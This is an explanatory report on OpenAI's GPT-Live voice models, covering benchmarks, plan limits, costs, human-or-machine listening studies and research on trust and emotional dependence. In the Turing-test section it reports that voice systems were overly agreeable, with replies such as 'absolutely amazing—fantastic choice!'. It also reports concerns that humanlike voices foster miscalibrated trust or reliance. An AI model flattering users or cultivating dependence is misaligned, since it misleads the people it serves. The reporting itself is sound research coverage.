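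Subscribers could also choose how much reasoning went into an answer. On the Instant setting, GPT-Live-1 sent harder questions to GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers quickly. On Medium and High, it sent them to GPT-5.5 Thinking, which reasons for longer first. Free users had a smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini, which could send hard questions only to the less thorough GPT-5.5 Instant.

The table below compares the two launch models with Advanced Voice Mode. The scores come from OpenAI's own tests, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. A dash means The Decoder gave no score.

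| | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans at launch | Go, Plus, Pro | Free | Previous system |
| Background model at launch | GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant | None |
| Reasoning levels | Instant, Medium, High | No choice | No choice |
| GPQA (science questions) | 84.2% on High | — | 45.3% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 75.2% on High | 31.6% | 0.7% |
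| Telecom support: tasks solved | About 65% on High, 37% on Instant | — | About 30% |
| Telecom support: time taken | About 385 seconds on High, 225 on Instant | — | About 385 seconds |
| Preferred to Advanced Voice Mode | 75.7% | 69.2% | — |

### What the benchmarks test

GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Advanced Voice Mode's score was closer to 25% than to GPT-Live-1's score on High.

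BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, requires a model to follow leads across the web and discard wrong ones. Most questions people ask a voice assistant are far easier to look up. Neither model should need High to find a museum's closing time, for example. The difference between 75.2% and 31.6% therefore probably overstates what a free user misses on an ordinary day.

In the telecom test, τ³-Voice Telecom, the voice handles a phone-service problem over several turns with a customer played by another AI model. OpenAI used its own variant of the test, with a customised simulated customer, so these scores are not comparable with results on the public version.

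All these launch results compare GPT-Live with OpenAI's previous product, which ran on a much older model. They show that ChatGPT Voice improved a great deal, but not how it compared with a rival such as Gemini Live.

### How much of the gain comes from delegation

The telecom scores are the best guide to this because they include GPT-Live-1 on two settings, Instant and High. Going from Instant to High changes the background model but not the voice model, and the success rate rises from about 37% to about 65%, a gain of 28 percentage points. Going from Advanced Voice Mode to GPT-Live-1 on Instant replaces the voice model and adds GPT-5.5 Instant behind it, but the success rate rises by only about 7 points. So roughly four-fifths of the total improvement appears only when a stronger reasoning model does the delegated work.

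Instant's main advantage over Advanced Voice Mode was speed. It took about 225 seconds per task, 160 fewer than Advanced Voice Mode. High took about as long as Advanced Voice Mode but solved more than twice as many tasks. If these times are averages over all the calls, a support line that took calls back to back would solve about six problems an hour with either Instant or High, and fewer than three with Advanced Voice Mode. Customers would presumably still prefer High, because it is more likely than Instant to solve their problem.

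OpenAI's safety documentation also suggests that the voice models need help with hard questions. To explain why it skipped one set of tests, OpenAI notes that both models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence evaluations. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1, when paired with the newer GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on Tau3, a broader set of customer-service tasks covering airlines, shops and telecoms.

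Comparing GPT-Live-1 on Instant with mini would best show what the larger voice model adds, since both delegate to GPT-5.5 Instant. Even this comparison would not isolate speech quality, because a better voice model could also score higher by delegating at the right moment.

The Decoder doesn't report any test with both Instant and mini. It compares High with mini on BrowseComp, and High with Instant on the telecom test. The gap of almost 44 points between High and mini on BrowseComp reflects both High's larger voice model and its more thorough background model. Judging by the telecom result, the background model probably accounts for most of the gap.

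Even so, mini answered about 45 times as many BrowseComp questions as Advanced Voice Mode. A free user with search and a competent model in the background was much better off than a paying user of the old voice, at least for finding information.

### The preference test

Benchmarks of this kind are a poor measure of whether the voice is pleasant to talk to. OpenAI tested that separately by having people compare each new model with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations lasting 5 to 10 minutes. The evaluation covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness. People preferred GPT-Live-1 in 75.7% of cases and GPT-Live-1 mini in 69.2%.

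The length of the conversations is a strength, because five minutes is enough for a few thinking pauses and at least one interruption, which a short clip might not contain. But it is probably too short for people to tire of the murmuring, or to find out whether they would miss the old voice after a week.

In OpenAI's own test, people preferred the old voice to GPT-Live-1 in about a quarter of comparisons, and to mini in nearly a third. Some may have chosen it because the new voice laughed at the wrong moment in that conversation, rather than because they consistently dislike full-duplex. Still, this many votes for the old voice make the complaints about GPT-Live less surprising.

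OpenAI's announcement reports no direct comparison of the two new models, but we can estimate how people would choose between them with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise preferences into a ranking. Each system has a strength, and the odds that people prefer one system to another equal the ratio of their strengths.

GPT-Live-1 won 75.7% of its comparisons and lost 24.3%, so its odds against Advanced Voice Mode were 75.7 / 24.3, or about 3.12. Mini's odds were 69.2 / 30.8, or about 2.25. If both faced the same opponent, its strength cancels out when one divides the first number by the second:

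3.12 / 2.25 ≈ 1.39

Odds of 1.39 to 1 mean that people would choose GPT-Live-1 over mini in about 58% of comparisons (1.39 / 2.39).

A 58% preference for the larger model is a small advantage. It could arise if about one person in six clearly preferred that model and everyone else chose at random. It could also arise if everybody heard a difference but disagreed about which voice was better, so it does not mean that the two are hard to tell apart.

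The estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give a sample size. With 200 comparisons for each model, the 95% range from chance alone would be roughly 47% to 68%, so people might even slightly prefer mini. With 1,000 each, it would be about 53% to 63%.

A more basic difficulty is that the old Advanced Voice Mode had one very noticeable fault, which was that it interrupted people. If most people rejected it for that reason, both new models would win easily because they interrupt less, even if one of them had a much better accent or more sensible replies. A direct comparison between the two new models might reveal differences that the earlier comparisons hid, so the true figure could be well above 58%, or below it.

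The 58% is also harder to interpret without knowing which reasoning level GPT-Live-1 used. If it used Instant, both models would have had the same background model, and the 58% would mostly reflect the difference between the voice models. If it used High, GPT-Live-1 would have had better answers but longer waits, and either might have influenced people's votes.

### Which old voice mini faced

The calculation assumes that the comparisons were against the same model, but they may not have been, because more than one model powered Advanced Voice Mode. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*, paying users started on GPT-4o and moved to the smaller GPT-4o mini after using up their GPT-4o minutes. Free users had GPT-4o mini from the start.

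In its launch announcement, OpenAI says only that people preferred both new models to "Advanced Voice Mode". But in its safety tests, the company compared each model with its own predecessor and listed the old system's smaller model separately as "AVM mini". It may well have set up the preference test the same way, comparing GPT-Live-1 mini with the old mini. That would make sense if OpenAI wanted to know whether each group of users was getting an improvement.

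If so, mini won its 69.2% against a probably weaker opponent, and the gap between the two new models is wider than it looks. Suppose people would have preferred the full version of Advanced Voice Mode to its mini version 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5. Mini's odds against the full version would then fall from 2.25 to 1.5. GPT-Live-1's odds against mini would be 3.12 / 1.5, or about 2.08, so it would win about 68% of the time. If people had preferred the full version only 55% of the time, GPT-Live-1 would beat mini about 63% of the time.

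So 58% is best treated as a low estimate if the old full model was at least as pleasant to talk to as the old mini. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a direct comparison.

No reviewer who praised or criticised GPT-Live at its launch appears to have compared how the two models sound. Engadget's reviewer and Willison, who gave some of the most detailed accounts, may both have used only the larger model. Free users who find the voice less impressive than reviewers described could therefore be right about the version they have.

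### GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip

ChatGPT has used newer models since October, and the way they are divided between plans has changed. By the end of that month, OpenAI's help page listed GPT-Live-1.1 for Plus and Pro and the smaller GPT-Live-1.1 Quip for Free and Go. The limits apply to a rolling 24-hour period.

| Plan | Model at launch | Model since October | Limit in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
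| Free | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | Limited; OpenAI gives no fixed figure |
| Go | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | 3 hours |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |
| Pro, $100 a month | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours |
| Pro, $200 a month | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1.1 | None, apart from safeguards against abuse |

Go subscribers have lost the most relative to other paying users. In July they had the same voice model as subscribers to the most expensive plan, but now they have the one free users get. They still get a fixed three-hour allowance, while the free allowance can change. It is unclear from the help page whether they kept the Medium and High settings. They may not be worse off than in July, since a newer small model can outperform an older large one, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of Quip with GPT-Live-1.

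"Free" and "paid" are therefore no longer good names for the two versions. A Go subscriber's complaint about the voice refers to the larger model if it was made in August, but to the smaller one if it was made in December.

Business Standard includes three hours of voice and Business Premium includes 15, after which each minute uses credits. Some Enterprise customers pay $0.05 per minute. Voice in the desktop app has separate limits, and work that people start by voice counts towards the same allowance as typed work.

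Because the period is rolling, the allowance doesn't reset at midnight. A Plus subscriber who talks from 8 to 10 a.m. and starts again at 8 p.m. will reach the limit at 9 p.m., and will presumably start to get time back at 8 the next morning. A conversation may end at the limit, though the user can continue in text. Under the old system, a subscriber who ran out of GPT-4o minutes could keep talking to GPT-4o mini, though the voice was worse.

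Besides improving accents, the 15 October update made speech recognition more accurate and kept the accent and voice more consistent when a conversation switches languages, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). The added consistency should help someone who asks in English how to order dinner in Korean, because a voice whose timbre or accent shifts between the explanation and the Korean phrase can sound like two speakers.

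OpenAI also says that GPT-Live-1.1 recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better, according to *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Letters are hard to recognise because context gives little help in correcting a mistake. If the model mishears one word in "a table for four by the window", the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear, but if it hears "D" for "B" in a booking code, the rest of the code doesn't reveal the mistake.

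Two news reports from late November both describe GPT-Live-1.1 as the model for Plus and Pro, so that part of the division seems to have lasted. Neither report includes benchmark scores or a new preference test, so the published figures of 75.7% and 69.2% describe models that ChatGPT's users have largely stopped using. The benchmark scores are also out of date because ChatGPT Voice can now delegate to models newer than GPT-5.5. Today's answers are probably better than those in July's tests, but the change in how pleasant the voice is to talk to hasn't been measured.

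### Why free users got the new voice

Voice usually costs more to provide than text because audio takes up many more tokens, the small units that a model processes. According to Axios, OpenAI said the cost of running the models had fallen enough for voice to make economic sense, so it was including free users from the first day. Giving them a smaller model presumably also lowered the cost.

OpenAI has not published its own costs. Developers who build GPT-Live-1 into their products pay $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, for the voice, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* specifies that the background model and its tools cost extra. At that rate, a free user who chatted for ten minutes a day would use about $15 worth of voice in a month. OpenAI's real cost must be lower than this price, and lower again for a small model, but it has to cover that cost for a very large number of people who pay nothing.

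The same arithmetic helps explain the limits on paid plans. At the developers' price, $100 buys a little over 33 hours, and a subscriber to the $100 Pro plan who talked for the full 15 hours a day would use that up on the third day. OpenAI must expect nearly all subscribers to talk much less than their plans allow.

GPT-Live keeps processing audio while nobody is talking, so silence adds to the expense of running it. Reviewers praised the way it waits while the user thinks, but it uses computing power for the whole pause.

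In November OpenAI gave developers a way to reduce this cost. 自由時報 reports that they can now put either generation of the larger model on standby after 5 to 60 seconds without speech. The model stops computing but stays connected until somebody speaks, and the price falls to $0.02 a minute. The five-second setting saves the most money, but a model on standby presumably can't notice that a caller has gone worryingly quiet and ask whether they are still there.

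## Whether listeners can tell the voice from a person's

Nearly everyone who liked GPT-Live or found it grating was describing how it felt to use. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether listeners can tell it from a person when they don't know in advance which they are hearing. Researchers have run such tests on other synthetic voices, and one group has independently measured GPT-Live's timing, but this evidence supports only a rough guess.

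### Why a preference test cannot answer the question

OpenAI's preference test showed that most people liked the new voices better than Advanced Voice Mode. This doesn't show that listeners would mistake the new voices for a person's, because every participant could have preferred one voice to the other while recognising both as artificial.

Asking listeners whether they prefer GPT-Live to a human speaker, instead of to Advanced Voice Mode, still wouldn't show whether they can tell the voice from a person's. They might prefer a patient machine to a distracted stranger while knowing which was which. Researchers would need a discrimination test, in which people listen to unlabeled humans and machines and say which is which.

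ChatGPT's users know they are talking to a machine, because they opened an app to do so. This could bias their impressions in either direction. Some will listen for flaws, and others will expect a robot and be easily impressed. A reviewer who says the voice almost felt human is describing a feeling, which doesn't show whether they could have told the voice from a person's if they hadn't known.

### What "indistinguishable" would mean in numbers

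If half the speakers are human and listeners can't tell which ones, they will be right about 50% of the time. But a small test can also produce an average near 50% by luck, so that average alone doesn't show that listeners can't tell the difference.

Suppose 400 people each take one five-minute call. Half of them talk to GPT-Live and half to a person, and afterwards each says which it was. If 212 are right, accuracy is 53%, and the 95% confidence interval is

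0.53 ± 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 400) ≈ 0.53 ± 0.049,

or about 48% to 58%. The interval includes 50%, so the callers may have been guessing. It also includes 57%, so they may have had a real advantage. It would be a mistake to announce from this that people can't tell the difference.

A better approach is to decide beforehand how large an advantage would matter, then collect enough calls to exclude it. If the limit is 55%, a test with 1,600 callers and an accuracy of 51% would be large enough, because the confidence interval would run from roughly 48.5% to 53.5%. With only 40 callers and an accuracy of exactly 50%, the interval would run from about 35% to 65%, so the test could not exclude 55% or even 60%.

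Average accuracy would be only 55% if one caller in ten always recognised the machine and the other nine guessed. A test should therefore also check whether some people can reliably recognise it, which requires several calls per person. Calls by the same person are not independent, so the simple formula above would make the interval too narrow.

Results also depend on how researchers score the answers. SquadStack, which sells AI agents for contact centres, reported that 70% of 503 listeners took at least one AI conversation for a human one. At a later event, where each participant heard two AI calls and two human ones, the company said 81% identified its agents as human. If it used the same rule, a participant who tossed a coin for each recording would have had a 75% chance of being counted, so 81% is roughly what one would expect from people who couldn't tell the difference. That would still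 be impressive, but much less so than 81% sounds. SquadStack's summary doesn't include how often listeners took real humans for machines.

### Recordings of single speakers

Synthetic voices have done best in tests that used short clips. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 80 sentences to each of two groups of 50 British listeners. Forty of the voices were human, and the other forty were made with software from the voice company ElevenLabs, either from scratch or by cloning a real person's voice from about four minutes of speech.

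Listeners called the invented voices human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the real ones. In the test with clones, they called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%. Lavan and colleagues also calculated d-prime, a measure of how well people can tell two things apart regardless of which answer they favour, where zero means they can't. It was 1.30 for the invented voices and 0.10 for the clones, which was not statistically different from zero. When another 50 listeners heard all three kinds of voice together, d-prime for clones was 0.13, barely distinguishable from zero. Listeners may therefore have had a slight ability to recognise clones, but probably too little to be useful.

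The test favored the machines, since every speaker read a prepared sentence aloud and the researchers removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings. They removed these sounds to make the comparison fair, but the sounds might have helped listeners identify the human speakers.

Both groups heard the same forty human recordings. Listeners called them human 81% of the time when the other voices were invented, but only 62% when the other voices were clones. How human a voice seems evidently depends on what else people have been hearing, which is another reason to be careful with the judgments of reviewers who came to GPT-Live after a year or two of Advanced Voice Mode.

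Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, kept more of the natural irregularities of speech. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers, again with ElevenLabs, and asked 300 listeners to judge clips that lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Both rates are clearly better than guessing, though about a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

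Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones. It rose to 83.3% when the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it, perhaps because people sound different when they stop reading. That experiment was small, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of length and scripting. Still, every listener in the main study correctly judged six recordings. All six were of real people, and five were unscripted, with audible mouth clicks and "ums".

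Practice may not help listeners much. According to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how people's brains responded to AI voices but did not make people better at identifying those voices.

It isn't clear whether GPT-Live's voices are more like Lavan's invented voices or the clones. OpenAI describes them only as predefined, with safeguards against imitating a real person. These studies also don't test a system that generates its own replies. ElevenLabs' software was given the words to speak, and in the unscripted clips those words came from a real person's answer.

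### Recordings of conversations

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran what they describe as the first Turing test for systems that take in speech and reply in speech. They recorded 28 people talking to nine such systems, in English or Chinese, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. They mixed the recordings with conversations between people in an online game and asked players whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025 they had collected 2,968 judgements from 397 players.

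None of the nine systems came close to passing. Players judged the real people to be human 86.7% of the time in English and 70.0% in Chinese, compared with 25.9% and 23.0% for GPT-4o. The highest rate for any system was 30.8%, for the English version of Kimi-K1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

GPT-4o is the most relevant of these systems because it powered Advanced Voice Mode, GPT-Live's predecessor. Players recognised GPT-4o as a machine about three-quarters of the time from less than a minute of audio. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether listeners could tell Advanced Voice Mode from a person. GPT-Live could sound much more human than GPT-4o and still be easy to recognise as a machine.

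Li and colleagues regard a system as having passed if people call it human more than half the time. That threshold is too low when players call real people human 87% of the time. If half the speakers were machines and players called those machines human 50% of the time, players would still be right in about 68% of cases. To be indistinguishable from a person on this measure, a system would also have to be called human about 87% of the time.

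The table below puts the studies on the same scale. The last column averages listeners' accuracy on people and on machines, which is what they would score if half the speakers were human.

| Study and voice | Machine called human | Person called human | Accuracy with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, cloned voices | 58% | 62% | 52% |
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 39% | 67% | 64% |
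| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices | 41% | 81% | 70% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o in Chinese | 23% | 70% | 74% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o in English | 26% | 87% | 80% |

The studies used different voices and listeners, so the order may not be entirely due to the kind of clip. But machines do seem easier to recognise when they have to hold a conversation.

Li and colleagues made the gaps between speakers similar in all the recordings, so timing can't explain this result. They also dropped many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because the systems couldn't imitate interruptions. GPT-4o failed even with its worst fault hidden, and this test would hardly have shown GPT-Live's main improvement.

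The systems' speaking style and the personality they projected were mostly what gave them away. Annotators rated their memory and logic close to human level, but found their rhythm too regular and their emotion flat. The systems rarely said "um" or used a hedge such as "probably", and they were too agreeable. One might reply to someone planning five days in Korea, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" It is not clear that a stronger background model would fix any of these problems. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning scores and how often players took the systems for human, but they compared only four systems, too few to establish much.

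Text-to-speech software reading a human-sounding script did somewhat better than most of the nine systems, and one program reached 37.8% in English. This suggests that the systems' wording was part of the problem. GPT-Live's murmurs and remastered voices may have removed some of these signs since, but nobody has repeated the experiment with it.

Players who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. Regular users of ChatGPT Voice might therefore be the hardest people to fool, at least with a voice they have heard before.

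### Timing in live conversation

In a live call, a voice system also has to time its speech. Bastani and Modarressi (2026) compared voice systems with people on this timing in *People Making Conversation*. They took 176 casual conversations between two people, found moments when one person paused and the other stayed silent, and put a voice system in the listener's place.

The commercial systems tested, including OpenAI's older GPT Realtime, replied at nearly every pause, and only the delay determined whether the reply came during the pause or after the speaker had resumed. Two open full-duplex models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, stayed silent at 39% and 22% of the pauses, which is closer to what people did but still far from it. When it was the system's turn, GPT Realtime typically talked for more than three times as long as the person had, which a caller might notice sooner than any flaw in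 the sound.

Bastani and Modarressi did not test GPT-Live, and neither did *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 other systems. *DuplexAct* argues that a good "mhmm" is not enough, because the listener's next turn also has to show that they understood. A machine could therefore time its "mhmm" well and still be recognizable as a machine from its next reply.

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the only independent benchmark found to include GPT-Live. It streamed the same synthetic user speech to seven systems, including the developer version of GPT-Live-1, which was tested in September with GPT-5.5 behind it. These are some of the timing results, shown as the share of test items each system passed.

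| | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a short listening sound during a long user turn | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Starts no speech during a 1.5-second pause | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Replies promptly after the user finishes | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Carries on when the user says "mhmm" or similar | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Stops for an interruption and addresses it | 93% | 90% | 100% |
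| All timing items | 86% | 70% | 77% |

GPT-Live had the highest overall timing score of the seven systems. It was much better than GPT-Realtime at ignoring a user's "mhmm" but slightly worse at waiting through a pause, even though reviewers often praised it for waiting.

GPT-Live's pause result is worse once network delay is removed. He and colleagues measured timing where the user would hear it, after the audio had crossed a connection that added about 1.5 seconds. GPT-Live's server also reports its own clock, so they could subtract the delay. Without it, GPT-Live spoke in 28 of the 30 pauses, and its overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%. In roughly 21 pauses, then, it had begun to speak before the user went on, and only the slow connection kept its words out of the silence. Those words may have arrived while the user was finishing the sentence, which the scoring rule for pauses did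 not penalise.

Bastani and Modarressi saw the same thing in the older commercial systems, where a slow response could be mistaken for deliberate waiting. It is disappointing in a full-duplex model, whose main advantage is supposed to be that it can decide to wait. He et al. could not correct the other commercial systems' scores in this way, so GPT-Live's lead over them is also uncertain.

The corrected score may be too harsh. The researchers made each pause by joining two halves of a sentence with silence, and the first half may have lacked the intonation of someone still thinking. They had also told the commercial systems to correct grammar on request, and GPT-Live sometimes did so unasked during the pause, with remarks such as "You don't need a comma". ChatGPT uses different instructions and a different connection. Engadget's reviewer had long conversations in the app without the voice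 cutting in, which would be hard to explain if it spoke during nine out of ten pauses.

On the server's clock, GPT-Live also began 21 of 30 answers between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds before the user had finished. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, but He and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people typically start speaking about 0.15 seconds before the other person stops. GPT-Live may therefore have lost marks for behaving like a person. With the delay included, its median reply came 1.2 seconds after the user finished, which is slow by human standards.

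Whispering might help a caller tell GPT-Live from a person, because people usually lower their voices in reply. In five test items, the user whispered a request, in some cases because a baby was asleep. GPT-Live never lowered its voice in response, even though it nearly always understood what the user needed. When users explicitly asked it to whisper, it did so in two cases out of ten, compared with eight for Gemini Live.

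All these scores come from small sets of 10 to 30 items, and He and colleagues did not measure how natural the systems sounded. They also did not give people the same test, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-Live's 86% or 56%.

### OpenAI's measurements for developers

When OpenAI released the developer version on 10 September 2026, it published more measurements than it had in July. Several concern conversation, including pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, reactions to background speech or to the user talking to someone else, and how long GPT-Live takes to start replying. The rest concern tasks such as solving customer-service problems, answering banking questions, or using software correctly when the user hesitates and changes their mind.

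He and colleagues found that GPT-Live-1 scored 16 points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on their own test, before correcting for delay. OpenAI reported a 30-point lead on Full Duplex Bench. The tests are different, so the gaps needn't match, but GPT-Live-1 scored higher on both.

The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench mostly counts how often a model takes the turn when it should and when it shouldn't, according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026). Version 1.5 adds overlapping speech, for instance when a third person talks to the user. The third version uses recordings of real people hesitating and correcting themselves, according to *What Did I Just Say?* (2026).

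The nearest thing to a comparison with people is the first version's check of whether a model's backchannels come at similar times to a human listener's. A voice could do well on that and still sound synthetic. OpenAI's announcement includes no test in which people judged whether GPT-Live was human.

### What a live test would need

An experiment that researchers have already run with text would be a good way to test whether listeners can tell the voice from a person's. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes the experiment, by Jones and Bergen, in which 284 people took part in eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side and then decided which was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

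GPT-4.5 did this in writing, where it had no voice that could reveal it and could take a moment to reply. It also needed instructions to play a particular human character, and did much worse without them. GPT-Live would presumably also do much worse without such instructions. Li and colleagues told several of their systems to play a friend or a taxi driver, and still had to discard conversations in which the system revealed that it was an AI. In its ordinary role as an assistant, ChatGPT might fail in the first minute just by revealing this, however good its voice.

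A spoken version would have to put the human and the machine on the same phone line, so that a difference in delay didn't reveal which was which. It should also test GPT-Live-1.1 and Quip separately, since most users now hear one or the other.

Even this would probably overstate how often people notice in ordinary life, because interrogators know that one of the speakers is a machine and try to identify it, while someone answering the phone has no such warning. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who talked to a sales caller named "Daniel" for several minutes before realising it was an AI. There is no indication that Daniel used GPT-Live, and one anecdote can't show how often people notice. Anecdotes also leave out the most convincing calls, because people who never realise they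 spoke to an AI can't report it.

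## The concern that users will trust or depend on a humanlike voice too much

A human-sounding voice might affect how people treat ChatGPT even when they know it is a machine. In coverage of GPT-Live's launch, The Deep View argued that people are more likely to believe something that sounds human, while GPT-Live still hallucinates, or states falsehoods as fact, like every other AI model. The Decoder argued that heavy users of voice models are especially prone to emotional dependence on AI, and that a voice that sounds and responds more like a person will probably make this worse.

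OpenAI had raised both possibilities two years earlier in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. The company warned that a human-like voice might lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust". It also warned that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. Some early testers had spoken as if they shared a bond with the model, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but were worth studying over a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Advanced Voice Mode later inspired the company's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being.

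### Whether people believe a more human voice

The trust argument assumes that GPT-Live makes the same errors as before, and that its voice leads people to believe them more readily.

The assumption about errors is only partly true, because GPT-Live does hallucinate, but on GPQA's science questions GPT-Live-1 on High was wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 55% for Advanced Voice Mode. At those rates, users would have to be about three and a half times as likely to believe the new voice's errors before they picked up more false answers per question. This is only an illustration, since everyday questions are easier and free users can't choose High. But greater accuracy also gives users less reason to check what the voice tells them, because they rarely catch it in a mistake.

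*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more human voice is more convincing. Each of the 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, heard an AI recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations to agree with the participant's first choice half the time. Half the recommendations came in an expressive voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one.

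Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, though no more competent, and it had no measurable effect on their decisions. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the rate at about 45% for the human-like voice and 42% for the mechanical one. The Deep View would predict a gap in that direction, but with only 162 disagreements per voice, it could easily be due to chance, and a true gap of ten points could easily go undetected. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how a voice as lifelike as GPT-Live's would affect people.

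Agreement had a clearer effect than the voice. When the AI agreed with participants, their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale, but when it disagreed, their confidence barely fell. This could matter for GPT-Live's listening sounds. Someone who describes their symptoms, suggests a wrong diagnosis and hears "mhmm, yeah" might take it as confirmation, though nobody appears to have tested this.

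Other evidence better supports The Deep View. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites an experiment by Voorveld and colleagues in which synthetic speech was more persuasive than equivalent text. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite a study by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even though the options stayed the same.

In a 2024 study with more than 3,800 participants, OpenAI compared the effects of GPT-4o's voice and human speakers on political opinions. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips, and AI conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. If part of the gap was due to GPT-4o's voice, a more human voice could narrow it.

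People may also trust AI advice so much already that a better voice would add little trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), whose experiments did not involve voice, found high trust even among people who had never used such a system. Participants followed advice from an AI of mixed reliability more often than advice from helpful humans, so sounding human would not obviously make an AI more trusted. Only feedback about the AI's failures reduced their reliance on it. ChatGPT's users don't usually get such feedback unless they check an answer elsewhere or act on it and get a bad result.

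There is fairly good evidence that people find a human-sounding voice more trustworthy, but only weak evidence that they act on its errors more often.

### What counts as attachment

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with AI, but that these studies do not show attachment in the strict psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Psychologists define an attachment figure as someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses when they are apart.

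A bond could do harm without meeting a clinical definition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes emotional reliance more practically, as potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

People can care about particular AI systems. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. The ChatGPT users petitioning to keep Standard voice are also fond of a voice that is less like a person in conversation than GPT-Live is. Familiarity may therefore matter as much as realism in how attached users become.

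### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The Decoder did not name the research behind its claim about heavy voice users. It probably meant two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which it had covered in *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*.

One was a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices used Advanced Voice Mode, with the neutral one instructed to be professional and emotionally distant and the engaging one to be more expressive and responsive. Some participants were given personal topics, such as what they were most grateful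 for, some were given impersonal ones, such as how history shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after adjusting for time spent, starting scores, age and gender. A dash means that Fang and colleagues highlighted no difference.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | People who spent more time, in any group |
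|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | Lonelier |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | — | +0.03 (not significant) | Socialised less |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | More dependent |
| Problematic use of the chatbot (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | More problematic use |

Voice users did slightly better than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Across all groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might have caused the declines.

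People assigned to discuss personal topics with the chatbot ended up less dependent on it than people free to talk about anything, but slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with every decision may therefore be at more risk of dependence than someone who talks to it about their childhood.

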